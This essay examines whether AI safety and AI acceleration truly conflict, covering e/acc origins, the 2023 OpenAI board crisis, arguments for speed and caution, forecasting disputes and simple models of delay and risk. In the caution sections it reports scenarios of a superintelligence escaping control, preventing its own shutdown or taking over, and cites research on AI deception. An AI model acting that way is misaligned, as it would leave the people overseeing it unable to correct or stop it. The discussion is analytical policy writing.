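# AI safety and AI acceleration: real opposition or false binary?

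## What do "safety" and "acceleration" mean in debates over AI policy?

In debates over artificial intelligence (AI) policy, *safety* and *acceleration* usually name two opposed aims. Safety advocates want limits on how, or how fast, companies develop AI, to reduce the risk of severe harm. Accelerationists want companies to develop and spread AI as fast as possible, with few restrictions. Since 2023, journalists have often described AI policy as a contest between these two camps, as have many people in them. Other writers call the contest a false binary, a two-way choice that misdescribes the options, the people or both. Each term has several meanings, and the dispute is hard to judge without separating them.

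### The basic terms

Most of the argument concerns *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that build them. A model is a program that developers train instead of writing line by line. In training, computers adjust the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until it performs well on very large amounts of text, images or tasks. A single general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and answer a medical question. The frontier moves as companies release stronger models. GPT-4, from the American company OpenAI, was at the frontier in March 2023, but newer models have long since surpassed it. The term is now standard in the industry. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an evidence review commissioned by governments, at least 12 companies have "Frontier AI Safety Frameworks", documents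 that describe the tests and precautions a developer intends to apply as its models grow more capable. That number more than doubled during 2025.

Frontier models need *compute*, the chips and computing time that companies use to train, test and run them. Engineers call running a finished model for its users *inference*.

*Capability research* is work meant to make models able to do more, such as a new training method that improves a model's mathematics. *Safety research* is work meant to make models less likely to cause harm. It includes alignment, the effort to make models pursue the goals people intend for them. Both definitions are based on the work's purpose, which may differ from its effects. *Automated AI research* is the use of AI systems to do the research that produces stronger AI systems. It matters to any argument about speed because it could speed up progress without a company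 hiring another scientist.

### Several kinds of acceleration, several kinds of safety

People who want to accelerate AI may want faster research into stronger models, wider use of existing models in hospitals, firms and schools, or fewer laws constraining research and adoption. Speakers often treat these as the same goal, but each can happen without the others. A hospital that buys an existing model to read X-rays speeds up adoption but does almost nothing to make the most advanced models more capable. A government that pays for data centres speeds up capability research without repealing any regulations.

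The most famous proposal to slow AI down, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), distinguished between training more powerful models and using existing ones. In this open letter of 22 March 2023, the institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories would not do so quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. In this debate, a *pause* is a halt to the training of stronger models, either for a fixed time or until developers meet certain conditions. The institute wrote that it did not mean "a pause on AI development in general", and it looked forward to an "AI summer" in which people would "reap the rewards" of existing systems. Nine days later, its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) repeated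 that the letter implied no ban on systems already on the market.

The institute opposed faster research into making the most advanced models more capable, but was content for people to keep using existing models. It also wanted much more regulation: new authorities, tracking of large pools of compute, outside audits, and legal liability for harm. It urged developers to help "dramatically accelerate" the building of governance systems.

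*Safety* also has several meanings. Some people use it to mean preventing catastrophe, such as deaths on a very large scale or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. Others mean preventing the harms that AI does now, such as biased software in criminal sentencing and hiring, mass surveillance, or pornographic fakes of real people. An engineer may mean product reliability, where the model does what its seller promises and does not "hallucinate", or state falsehoods as fact. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) sorted the warnings of the time into five areas: killer robots, job loss, bias, privacy and national security. Official usage is broad too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, covers risks ranging from cyber misuse to reliability failures, according to CADE's short news summary, *Second International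 AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*.

Progress on one kind of safety can leave the others unchanged or make them worse. A model that makes fewer coding errors is a more reliable product, but it is also a better tool for a criminal trying to break into a bank's computers. People who worry about different harms also compete for attention. In a passage quoted by Semafor, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer science researchers at Princeton, objected that the pause letter "presents a speculative, futuristic risk" and distracts from real problems. A Semafor commentator complained that wealthy donors had made extinction the main topic in Silicon Valley, while the working conditions of data labellers and the use of stolen artwork in training drew little notice.

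Safety and acceleration each have three meanings, so whether they conflict depends on which meanings are intended, and the slogan "safety versus speed" does not specify them. Preventing catastrophe and speeding up capability research seem to conflict, at least at first sight, because slower research would leave more time for tests and precautions. Product reliability and adoption seem to support each other, since a hospital will not keep paying for a tool that invents diagnoses. Whether reducing present harms conflicts with deregulation depends largely on whether the existing rules work.

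### How the two-camp story formed

The accelerationist label "e/acc", short for *effective accelerationism*, began as something close to a joke among friends. Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of internet culture, traces the label's earliest known uses to 31 May and 1 June 2022, when a few Twitter users took credit for "inventing a new philosophy with the boys". The name plays on effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good, and many of whom rank preventing an AI catastrophe among the highest priorities. The first reactions to e/acc were mixed. In The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, Nadia Asparouhova recalls that several users asked, with an expletive, what it was.

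Two writers using the pseudonyms Beff Jezos and bayeslord published a fuller statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, on 10 July 2022. Beff Jezos later turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The pair argued from thermodynamics that life and intelligence arose because matter tends to arrange itself to capture free energy. They saw capitalism as a larger form of the same process, in which competition moves resources to whatever proves useful. They argued that regulators rely on crude models of society and on information that degrades as it moves up a hierarchy, so control from above suppresses the variety that adaptation needs. They concluded that people should help speed up the process and let the free market find uses for each new technology.

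The physics does not support that conclusion, because even if the universe did favour ever greater use of energy, it would not follow that anyone ought to speed up the process. A reader made this point in a comment on the post, with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a cancer patient because her body's nutrients will return to the ecosystem. The *Notes* still mattered later as a founding document because, in the movement's first summer, they named an opponent, the "anti-AGI factions" of effective altruism. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks.)

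The pause letter of March 2023 gave the safety side a common document. It has gathered more than 31,000 signatures, including Elon Musk's, but Semafor noted that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not signed. Reporters had not yet settled on two camps, and Semafor described some researchers who wanted to race ahead, some who wanted caution, some who cared mainly about social harms, and some who wanted to stop progress indefinitely.

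That autumn, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) drew a much sharper line between safety and acceleration in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He professed belief in accelerationism, which he defined as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", and argued that any slowing of AI would cost lives. Under the heading "The Enemy", he listed names that he said a campaign against technology had used for six decades, including "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He thus treated fear of catastrophe, concern about present harms and ordinary corporate caution as a single hostile idea. His list of "patron saints" began with the accounts of Beff Jezos and bayeslord.

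The story of two opposing camps took hold in the press after 17 November 2023, when the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for being "not consistently candid in his communications". Nearly all the staff threatened to quit, and Altman returned within five days, with a new board. The directors had explained very little, so reporters turned to the two camps for an explanation. Lichtenberg and Ivanova (2023), in *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman’s firing the biggest tech scandal*, described a "leading early theory" that linked the dismissal to a schism between "accelerationists" and "doomers". The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* called the sides "doomers" and "boomers". The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published Goudarzi (2023), *A tale of two camps*, and by December Quillette's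 *To Accelerate or Decelerate AI* (2023) was describing an "accel/decel" split at the heart of the struggle. Waite (2023), in *Doomer vs Accelerationist*, explained the terms for readers of the culture magazine *Dazed*, defining a doomer as someone with a high "p(doom)", half-joking shorthand for the probability that AI destroys our chances of a meaningful life.

This reading had some basis. Lichtenberg and Ivanova cited a person with direct knowledge who had told Bloomberg that Altman and the board clashed over the pace of development. But the people who made the decision have mostly given another reason. Helen Toner, one of the directors, wrote after leaving the board that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" (Robison 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members*). She said the issue was whether the board could supervise the company. In March 2024 OpenAI published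 a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers had examined more than 30,000 documents. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

OpenAI had an interest in that finding because it had already taken Altman back. Toner, who had lost her board seat, had no such interest but gave much the same account in the trial of Musk's lawsuit against the company. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports her testimony about a "pattern of behavior" that concerned Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist in 2023, confirmed in court that he had written to the board about a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman rejected the description.

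Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reports that former directors maintain safety concerns made it necessary to dismiss the chief executive, and that the new board denies this. The directors' job was to see that OpenAI built AGI safely, which they could not do if they could not trust what the chief executive told them. Still, the episode that did most to popularise the two-camp story was probably more about honesty and control than about speed.

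### Four claims in the two-camp picture

Anyone who describes AI policy as a conflict between safety and acceleration makes four claims at once. Each can be false while the others are true, so the binary can be partly false. For instance, faster AI development might reduce safety even if most people belonged to neither camp.

The view that safety and acceleration are opposed rests mostly on the claim that they are exclusive, so that more of one means less of the other. In his manifesto, Andreessen disputes the common belief that economic growth and a clean environment are exclusive in the same way. He points out that Americans emit less carbon per head than they did a century ago, although they are far richer. One figure for one country does not prove that growth is harmless, but it does show that the trade-off is not inevitable. Andreessen does, however, treat caution and AI progress as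 rivals. If the claim is false for AI, there may still be two angry camps, but nobody has to choose between safety and acceleration.

The safety and acceleration camps don't seem to include everyone in the AI debate. The technology critic Molly White argues in *Effective obfuscation* that effective altruists and effective accelerationists both assume a super-powerful AGI is just around the corner, which "leaves little room" for the harm AI does to people today. A columnist in Prospect makes a similar complaint, and would rather discuss the heavy American and British bias in the text that developers use for training. The Economist found that Meta and Apple also fitted neither side. Meta was giving its models away in the hope that other firms' inventions would eventually serve its own business, and Apple hardly mentioned AI.

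Even if everyone took a side on one question, the sides might be different on the next. Talk of two camps assumes *one axis*, meaning that a person's view on pausing frontier training predicts their views on everything else in AI policy. A single line from left to right similarly misplaces libertarians, who want low taxes, as many conservatives do, and legal drugs, as many on the left do. In the debate over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, both sides have appealed to safety. The Economist reported that supporters thought open models safer because outsiders could inspect them, while opponents feared that criminals would use them. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days during the crisis, had called himself a doomer three months earlier. In the same post, which Waite reproduces, he also said he was "basically e/acc on literally everything except"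 the attempt to build human-level AI.

The remaining claim is that the camps behave differently when they hold power. Ronald Reagan campaigned in 1980 on balancing the US federal budget, but the national debt nearly tripled during his presidency, so voters could learn little from his views on deficits about what he would do. In what looks like a similar case, some 350 scientists and executives, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-line statement in May 2023 that AI posed a "risk of extinction". According to The Economist, none of the companies behind it paused its own work on more potent models. The signatories may still have been sincere, because an executive can fear the technology and also believe that a less careful rival would take the lead if the company stopped. But outsiders cannot predict a company's next decision from its leaders' stated fears. They would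 have to compare what worried and unworried leaders do when they face the same choice.

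## What do the two camps disagree about, and what do they share?

A chief executive's stated fears may be a poor guide to what the company will do, but they can still be right or wrong. Accelerationists and safety advocates each have a coherent argument, and the two arguments lead to policies that no government could carry out at the same time. If the opposition between the camps is real, these arguments are the best place to look for it.

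### The case for speed

Accelerationists argue that AI will save lives and reduce poverty, so every year of delay means the deaths of people AI could have saved. They think a catastrophe is unlikely, or that people would have time to correct it. They also expect restrictions on AI to concentrate power among a few companies and officials.

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published four months before his manifesto, Andreessen (2023) argued that smarter people do better at almost everything and that human intelligence has raised living standards about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. He expected AI to multiply that intelligence, and he promised a patient tutor for every child, a collaborator for every scientist, faster growth, new medicines and fewer deaths in war, because commanders would have better advice. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, objected that Andreessen had listed the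 successes of intelligence and left out the weapons it produced. Jacobs also doubted that armies kill so many people because they lack information. These are good objections to the claim that AI will improve everything, but accelerationists need only the weaker claim that it will do much more good than harm.

In his manifesto, Andreessen argues that letting people die by holding back the AI that would have saved them is "a form of murder", according to 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen manifesto says AI regulation is a form of murder*. TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto* lists car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire among his examples of preventable deaths. But holding back AI is more like a drug regulator asking for one more trial than like murder, which requires an intent to kill. Patients die during the wait if the drug works, but the wait saves lives if the drug is poisonous.

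In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), Barnett, who has worked at the forecasting group Epoch AI, says he would delay AI by a year to cut the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not by a decade to cut it by one point. This is because he estimates that nearly a billion people would die during that decade from diseases and ageing that AI could have treated.

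Accelerationists differ on why a catastrophe is unlikely. Andreessen calls the fear that AI will decide to kill us a "category error". He says AI is code that people own and control, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also complains that people who predict doom never say what evidence would prove them wrong. Barnett argues from history that planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed the next version. He thinks AI is following the same path, since each generation of models has been better at doing what users want and at following its safety guidelines. Supporters of e/acc make a similar argument, which The New Atlantis summarises as "we will only learn by doing".

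Accelerationists' distrust of restriction goes back to the founding e/acc texts, which argue that regulators know too little to steer a complex society. Andreessen adds that some supporters of regulation stand to profit from it. He borrows this idea from economists who studied the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely thought drink was ruining the country, and bootleggers supported it because they made money by selling alcohol illegally. In AI, he says, the sincere worriers give cover to chief executives who want a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from start-ups and free open-source rivals. He cites the banking reform of 2010 as a precedent, because campaigners wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail" and those banks are now much larger.

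### The case for caution

Safety advocates worry most about *superintelligence*, AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. They argue that if people lost control of such a system they could never regain it, that no current method can rule out losing control, and that by waiting we would give up little compared with what we would protect.

The best-known version of the argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, and Nate Soares. In *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, Kaste (2025) reported on American public radio Soares's warning that time is running out. Developers train a model until it behaves well on the cases they can check, but they don't write its goals and can't yet identify them from its parameters. On this argument, a system far cleverer than its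 makers would be very good at achieving whatever goals it acquired in training, and most possible goals include no particular concern for people. It could therefore kill people without hating them, as a builder might kill ants by pouring concrete over their nest.

This also answers Andreessen's argument that AI will no more come alive than a toaster will. A chess program isn't alive and doesn't care about winning, but it will still beat a grandmaster. The risk depends on whether a system reliably steers events towards some result, and companies are trying hard to build systems that do.

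Safety advocates accept that engineers usually learn from failure. After a plane crash, people who were not on board can investigate the cause and make later planes safer. But if a superintelligence escaped human control and killed everyone, or simply made sure that nobody could switch it off, people would have no chance to fix the mistake in a later version.

One can hold this view without sharing Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of doom. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks there is a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Christiano would pause progress in the algorithms behind frontier models until alignment and security had caught up.

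Katja Grace wants the public to know the harms of unchecked AI. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she argues that the harm from stopping AI too much is "minuscule" next to the harm from stopping it too little. She is impatient with allies who fear that a halt might never end, and compares them to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as useful as its supporters believe, she says, people are unlikely to forget about it.

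In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter based on these premises, calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and kept under control, and the public firmly supported developing it. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the one-line extinction statement of 2023, reported more than 50,000 signatures soon after the launch. The signatories included five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, religious leaders, and politicians of the left and right. In a poll published with the letter, about two in three American adults said that nobody should create superintelligence, at least until it is proven safe and controllable.

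The prohibition would still let hospitals and firms use the AI they already have. But the letter didn't explain how anyone would enforce it, as the policy analyst Dean Ball and others pointed out. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that statements of consensus motivate people to work out the details. That is a fair defence of a petition, but a law would need those details from the start. It would have to define superintelligence before anyone had built it and give inspectors some way to recognise a forbidden project.

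The letter's signatories would put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to convince scientists and the public before building a superintelligence. Barnett has "a presumption of liberty, not caution", so he wants the people who propose a restriction to justify it first. When nobody can prove much either way, the policy depends almost entirely on who bears the burden of proof.

### What does a year of delay cost?

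Both camps expect large benefits from AI, so their dispute about delay is mainly a factual one about how much risk it would remove. Rough arithmetic shows why this matters so much. About eight billion people are alive, and about 60 million die each year. If we assume, very generously, that AI would have prevented all those deaths, a year's delay means 60 million more deaths. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average, which is one per cent of eight billion. So, counting only people alive today, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses if it cuts the risk by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point.

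Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 50% can easily believe that a year of careful work would reduce it by one percentage point. Someone who puts it at 0.1% cannot, because there is only a tenth of a point to remove. These two people could have the same values and still support opposite policies. The calculation leaves out poverty and the extra decades that people might live if AI cured ageing, which economists' formal models of delay can include. Barnett's figure for a ten-year delay is also too high, because only about 600 million people die in a decade from all causes. His conclusion about that case still holds, since a one-point cut in risk would save only 80 million people.

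Barnett says he prefers short-term effects because they are the only ones that anyone can predict reliably. But the largest benefit he predicts, a cure for the diseases of old age, also depends on technology that doesn't exist. Evidence could help refine the estimated harm from delay, which would rise if AI began to shorten the time between discovering a drug and treating patients, and fall if hospitals, factories and clinical trials turned out to be the bottleneck.

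Values matter most when the estimated risk is small. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. He estimated that a civilisation spread across the cosmos could support more than 10²³ people. If those lives count, reducing the risk of extinction by even a millionth of a percentage point is worth more than all the lives that faster progress could save. *Longtermism* is the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions in this way.

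Barnett rejects Bostrom's argument as a reason to delay AI. He says experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do over 20 years, so nobody should trust a claim about the next billion years. He also argues that extinction by AI would differ from extinction by asteroid. An asteroid might leave a dead planet, but an AI that killed everyone would still exist and might settle the cosmos itself. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement", which would be terrible for the eight billion people who died but could still leave a universe full of intelligent life.

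That comforts only people who think an AI civilisation would be worth about as much as a human one. Bostrom used the phrase "a Disneyland without children" for a possible future with splendid technology and nobody conscious to enjoy it. Barnett thinks this worry rests on a confusion about consciousness, because he sees no reason why only biological brains should matter morally. He may be right, but nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines. Even if the machines were happy, many people would rather their own grandchildren inherited the world.

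Barnett also argues that delay is pointless unless it permanently changes the far future, since AI will end up running the world anyway. But if careful developers would build systems that leave people alive and hasty ones would not, the difference is permanent, because extinction is irreversible.

No experiment can show how much weight to give to people who do not yet exist, so the two camps may never settle this disagreement. Safety advocates do not need to win it. The letter calling for a prohibition does not mention future generations, and someone who cares only about people alive today has enough reason to sign it if the risk is more than a few per cent and a delay would remove much of that risk.

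### Could people correct a failure in time?

This is also a question of fact, but it is hard to test because the evidence comes from systems that people can still control. Barnett says that today's models behave well in the vast majority of conversations, and he sees almost no evidence that this is an act, beyond the "bare logical possibility". That claim was already too strong when he wrote it, since Kaste's 2025 reading list for listeners had included research into AI "faking" and deception.

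Good behaviour in current models is still some evidence that later models will behave well, but it doesn't show what a model would do with power it has never had. Researchers can learn more by giving models a chance to misbehave when nobody appears to be watching, and by repeating the test as models become more capable. Safety advocates ought to worry less if much stronger models kept passing for reasons that researchers understood, and accelerationists ought to worry more if good behaviour declined as models became harder to stop. Such tests would partly meet Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis.

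The history of planes and lifts also supports a slower pace than Barnett wants. A reader of his essay pointed out that people adapt to a technology more easily when it arrives gradually. Airlines learned from millions of flights in one generation of aircraft before they bought the next. A company that replaces its model every few months gives customers far less time to discover the old one's flaws. Learning by doing is therefore a much better argument for adopting existing models widely than for rushing to build stronger ones.

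Another reader suggested that governments speed up useful systems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and hold back dangerous ones. Barnett replied that specialised tools would do much less for human health than general-purpose agents able to replace workers across many jobs. He noted that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced the MRI scanner, because the scanner also needed other industries, such as large plants for liquefying helium. In his view, agents that could build up a whole economy are the most useful kind of AI, and "their utility is precisely what makes them risky".

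If Barnett is right, a ban that prevented the danger would also prevent the greatest benefits, which would be the strongest reason to think that speed and safety are incompatible at the frontier. Safety advocates can agree with him and still prefer to wait.

### Who should have the power to stop AI?

The dispute about restriction is mostly about whether to distrust regulators or laboratories more. Both camps fear that a few people will gain too much power, but they fear different people. Andreessen worries about large AI companies that write the rules together with friendly officials. Christiano sees the danger in the laboratories' own systems. Mowshowitz quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's summary of Christiano's view, which is that without a slowdown there is a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence "powerful enough to overthrow the government" within a year.

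They also disagree about whether a halt would be lifted once the danger had passed. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress now depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart. Investors scare easily, so a pause would probably become an "AI winter", a long period with little money and little progress. Grace thinks a very long halt is unlikely. There are historical examples to support both views. In 1974 biologists agreed to stop some gene-splicing experiments, then resumed them within two years under new safety rules. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and the ban lasted half a century.

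In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), the economics blogger Nicholas Decker argues that AI companies can reduce the risk by monitoring their models more closely or by waiting when something looks dangerous, but that only a company with a lead over its rivals can do so. If the leading companies stopped alone, he argues, the others would catch up and the race would become riskier. This is a good argument against a company stopping by itself, but it doesn't apply to a prohibition that binds every company. Decker's post carried an advertisement for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, though he says the sponsor had no influence on his views.

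Researchers can gather evidence about institutions by checking whether licensing rules have kept small firms out of other industries, and whether governments have lifted restrictions once the conditions for lifting them were met. But one bad regulator does not prove that the next will be bad, and people rarely change their minds about government because of a single case.

### How much depends on forecasts?

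*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 27 November 2026) shows how far two well-informed people can differ over dates. The debaters were Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who works at the AI Futures Project, which published the scenarios *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*. They disagreed most about the "software-only singularity", a runaway improvement in AI that would need no extra chips.

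In that scenario, the supplies of chips and data stay fixed, except for data that AI systems generate themselves. Better AI systems find more efficient ways to use the same chips for AI research, which produces still better systems. If this loop runs long enough before it stops, it might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance of happening within three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. Unless something slows the companies down substantially, he expects people to lose control to misaligned systems within a couple of years. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

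The same gap appears in the wider argument. In early November, Decker wrote that there was "no realistic path" to AI killing everyone for at least three years. Later that month, Christiano warned of a meaningful risk that AI would take over within 6 to 12 months.

Time will test these forecasts, but perhaps not decisively. Suppose Erdil gives a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029, Kokotajlo gives 50%, and an observer thinks they are equally likely to be right. If 2029 arrives without an explosion, the observer's confidence in Erdil's view should rise only from 50% to about 62%. An explosion would raise the observer's confidence in Kokotajlo's view to about 71%, but by then it might be too late to use the information. Earlier signs would therefore be more valuable, and the most direct is whether automated research speeds up progress when a company's supply of chips stays the same.

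Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, while Kokotajlo wants the companies to slow down now. Patel, who had expected a debate, was surprised by how much they agreed on. Both thought that even the lower of their estimates, a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion within a few years, was high enough to demand a serious plan. They also agreed that antagonising China is a mistake if superintelligence may require a global treaty.

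However, people's forecasts alone do not determine which camp they belong to. In an earlier discussion at Epoch AI, Barnett and Erdil estimated when the American economy would start growing by more than 5% a year, presumably because of AI. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives Barnett's median as roughly 2035–2040 and Erdil's as 2055–2060. Barnett expected powerful AI about 20 years sooner than Erdil did, and still wants to accelerate it. Erdil's forecast seems to have shortened considerably. When he appeared on Patel's podcast in 2025, Patel titled the opening section "AGI will take another 3 decades". Economic growth, AGI and full automation are different milestones, so the dates aren't strictly comparable, but Erdil has moved towards Kokotajlo's timetable without joining his call to slow down.

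People who expect superintelligence soon will want to slow or stop AI only if they also expect it to treat us badly. If they trust it, they will want it sooner. Patel identified the other important crux of the debate as how AI systems will treat us if they come to outnumber and outthink us, and whether it matters that today's systems mostly seem nice.

### Are the two camps one family?

Some critics think this whole quarrel takes place inside a single ideology. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres call it TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping movements:

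- transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human beings
- extropianism, an early and very optimistic form of transhumanism
- singularitarianism, the expectation that machine intelligence will soon race past our own
- cosmism, which looks forward to spreading intelligence through the universe
- rationalism, here meaning an online community devoted to better reasoning
- effective altruism
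- longtermism

In a passage quoted by Mindplex, Torres describes the shared vision as a "techno-utopian" future in which people become immortal and trillions of our descendants live among the stars, with superintelligent AGI as the most direct way to get there. People who want to slow AI and people who want to speed it up can share this hope. The subheading of Torres's Truthdig essay, *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, called the accelerationists' quarrel with effective altruists "an arcane philosophical rift".

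Gebru and Torres also trace the pursuit of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement, as indicated by the title of their paper, which appears on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. If they are right, we have a reason to look for old prejudices in the new ideas. But we can't judge whether an idea is true from its origins. Eugenicists such as Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed much of modern statistics, and methods such as the correlation coefficient are still valid.

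In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates the social effects of automated systems, Müller and Spielkamp argue that optimists and pessimists both treat AGI as inevitable. In their view, this leads people to ask only how to live with a coming superintelligence, and no longer what kinds of AI they want. The optimists expect it to solve climate change, perhaps through fusion power, while the pessimists fear it will kill us. With attention on these predictions, people stop discussing the water that data centres use today.

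They also object to false precision. Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe come from expert opinions about something that has never happened, not from repeated trials like coin tosses. Multiplying such an estimate by an almost infinite number of future people makes the expected harm so large that no present violation of human rights can outweigh it. They also see why companies might like this result. If AI stays under control, profits are safe, and if it doesn't, profits will hardly matter, so talking about extinction costs a company little money in the near term.

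The charge of false precision is strong against Bostrom's sum, but it doesn't show that the camps are on the same side. Barnett makes nearly the same complaint about "inserting astronomically large numbers" into an argument, but he uses it to defend faster AI, while Müller and Spielkamp use it to argue for human rights and democratic control. The charge of inevitability fits the October 2025 letter badly, because people who sign a call to prohibit superintelligence must think that people can decide not to build it.

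Brennan asks in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* whether the label is informative. We can infer very little from it about how fast someone thinks AI should be developed. Barnett still calls himself an effective altruist. He writes in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that he supports most of the movement's principles, such as using evidence and prioritizing the largest problems, but disagrees with most of its members about whether to slow AI down. wolajacy goes further, accepting that AI brings at least a moderate risk of human extinction and that the far future matters enormously, and Yudkowsky and Soares would agree with both points. But wolajacy thinks that never developing superintelligence would be an even worse fate, and writes "if no one builds it, everyone dies", reversing the title of their book.

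Accelerationists and safety advocates both believe that somebody could soon build superintelligence, but they disagree about whether to ban it. The dispute is real, and their shared belief makes it worse, because someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy has no reason to campaign for or against a ban.

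## Does faster AI progress always mean more risk?

Most people who argue about a ban assume that slower progress would be safer, and disagree about how much safer and whether the added safety is worth the delay. If the assumption is right, frontier AI development can't be both fast and safe. Economists and philosophers have tested this assumption with small mathematical models, and in several of them faster progress makes a catastrophe less likely. Governments can't use these models to decide what to do, because nobody has measured the quantities that go into them, but the models do show which facts the answer depends on.

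### Danger per year and danger per step

*State risk* is danger per unit of time spent in a dangerous condition. While the United States and the Soviet Union kept thousands of missiles ready to launch, each year brought another chance of a fatal false alarm, so a shorter Cold War would have been safer. *Step risk* is danger per advance made. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists wondered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, but their calculations ruled it out. Had the danger been real, the world would have faced it once, during the test, however long the preparations took. Bostrom introduced the distinction in his book *Superintelligence*, according to Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), and the philosopher Toby Ord calls step risk "transition risk".

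Advanced AI could carry two kinds of risk. The first grows with time. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a paper on how a laboratory should divide its chips, the economist Li Gan (2026) explains that a model in use has repeated opportunities to be misused or to act against its developers' intentions. The second is that training a stronger model may be dangerous in itself, however fast or slowly AI advances.

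Suppose that companies will build ten more generations of models, and that each generation brings a 1% risk of catastrophe for every year it is the newest. The total risk is about 18% if each generation lasts two years and about 10% if each lasts one, so faster progress lowers the risk. If each generation instead brings a single 2% risk when its developers first train it, the total is about 18% at either pace.

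Speed does no harm in either case. Slower progress is safer only if people use the extra time to learn something that reduces the danger. In Gan's model, if they learn nothing, moving chips from capability research to safety research raises the total risk, because the world spends longer at each dangerous level.

### How long is it worth waiting?

A simple formula puts learning and state risk together. If people wait *t* years before building superintelligence, the total risk is roughly

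p·exp(−rt) + b·t

Here *p* is the risk of catastrophe from building AI now, *r* is the rate at which waiting lowers that risk, and *b* is the yearly background risk from other causes that a successful AI would prevent. The AI risk shrinks as researchers learn, while the total background risk grows with every year of delay. People should stop waiting when another year would add as much background risk as it would subtract from the AI risk.

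If *p* = 20%, *r* = 10% and *b* = 0.5%, the best wait is about 14 years, which cuts the total risk from 20% to about 12%. If *b* is 2% instead, the first year of waiting removes about two percentage points of AI risk but adds two points of background risk, so the best wait is zero. Two people who agree about the danger of AI and the value of safety research, but disagree about *b*, would then support opposite policies, one favoring a pause and the other acceleration.

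The longest delays make sense at a moderate learning rate, when safety research makes steady progress. With *b* back at 0.5%, the best wait is again zero if waiting lowers the AI risk by only 2% a year, because that reduction is too small to justify the added background risk. If waiting lowers the AI risk by 50% a year, the best wait is about six years, because researchers soon remove most of the risk. If alignment is hopeless and waiting teaches researchers nothing, the formula gives no reason to pause. It doesn't apply to a permanent ban on superintelligence, because it assumes that somebody will build it eventually.

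Much of the disagreement is about what belongs in *b*. If it covers only the destruction of civilisation, it may be small. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, set the present risk at about 0.1% a year, to match an often-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. If AI would remove all of that risk, the best wait in the example is 30 years. Governments could also lower *b*. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that they could delay other dangerous technologies, such as some kinds of synthetic biology, along with AI. A longer wait for superintelligence would then add less danger.

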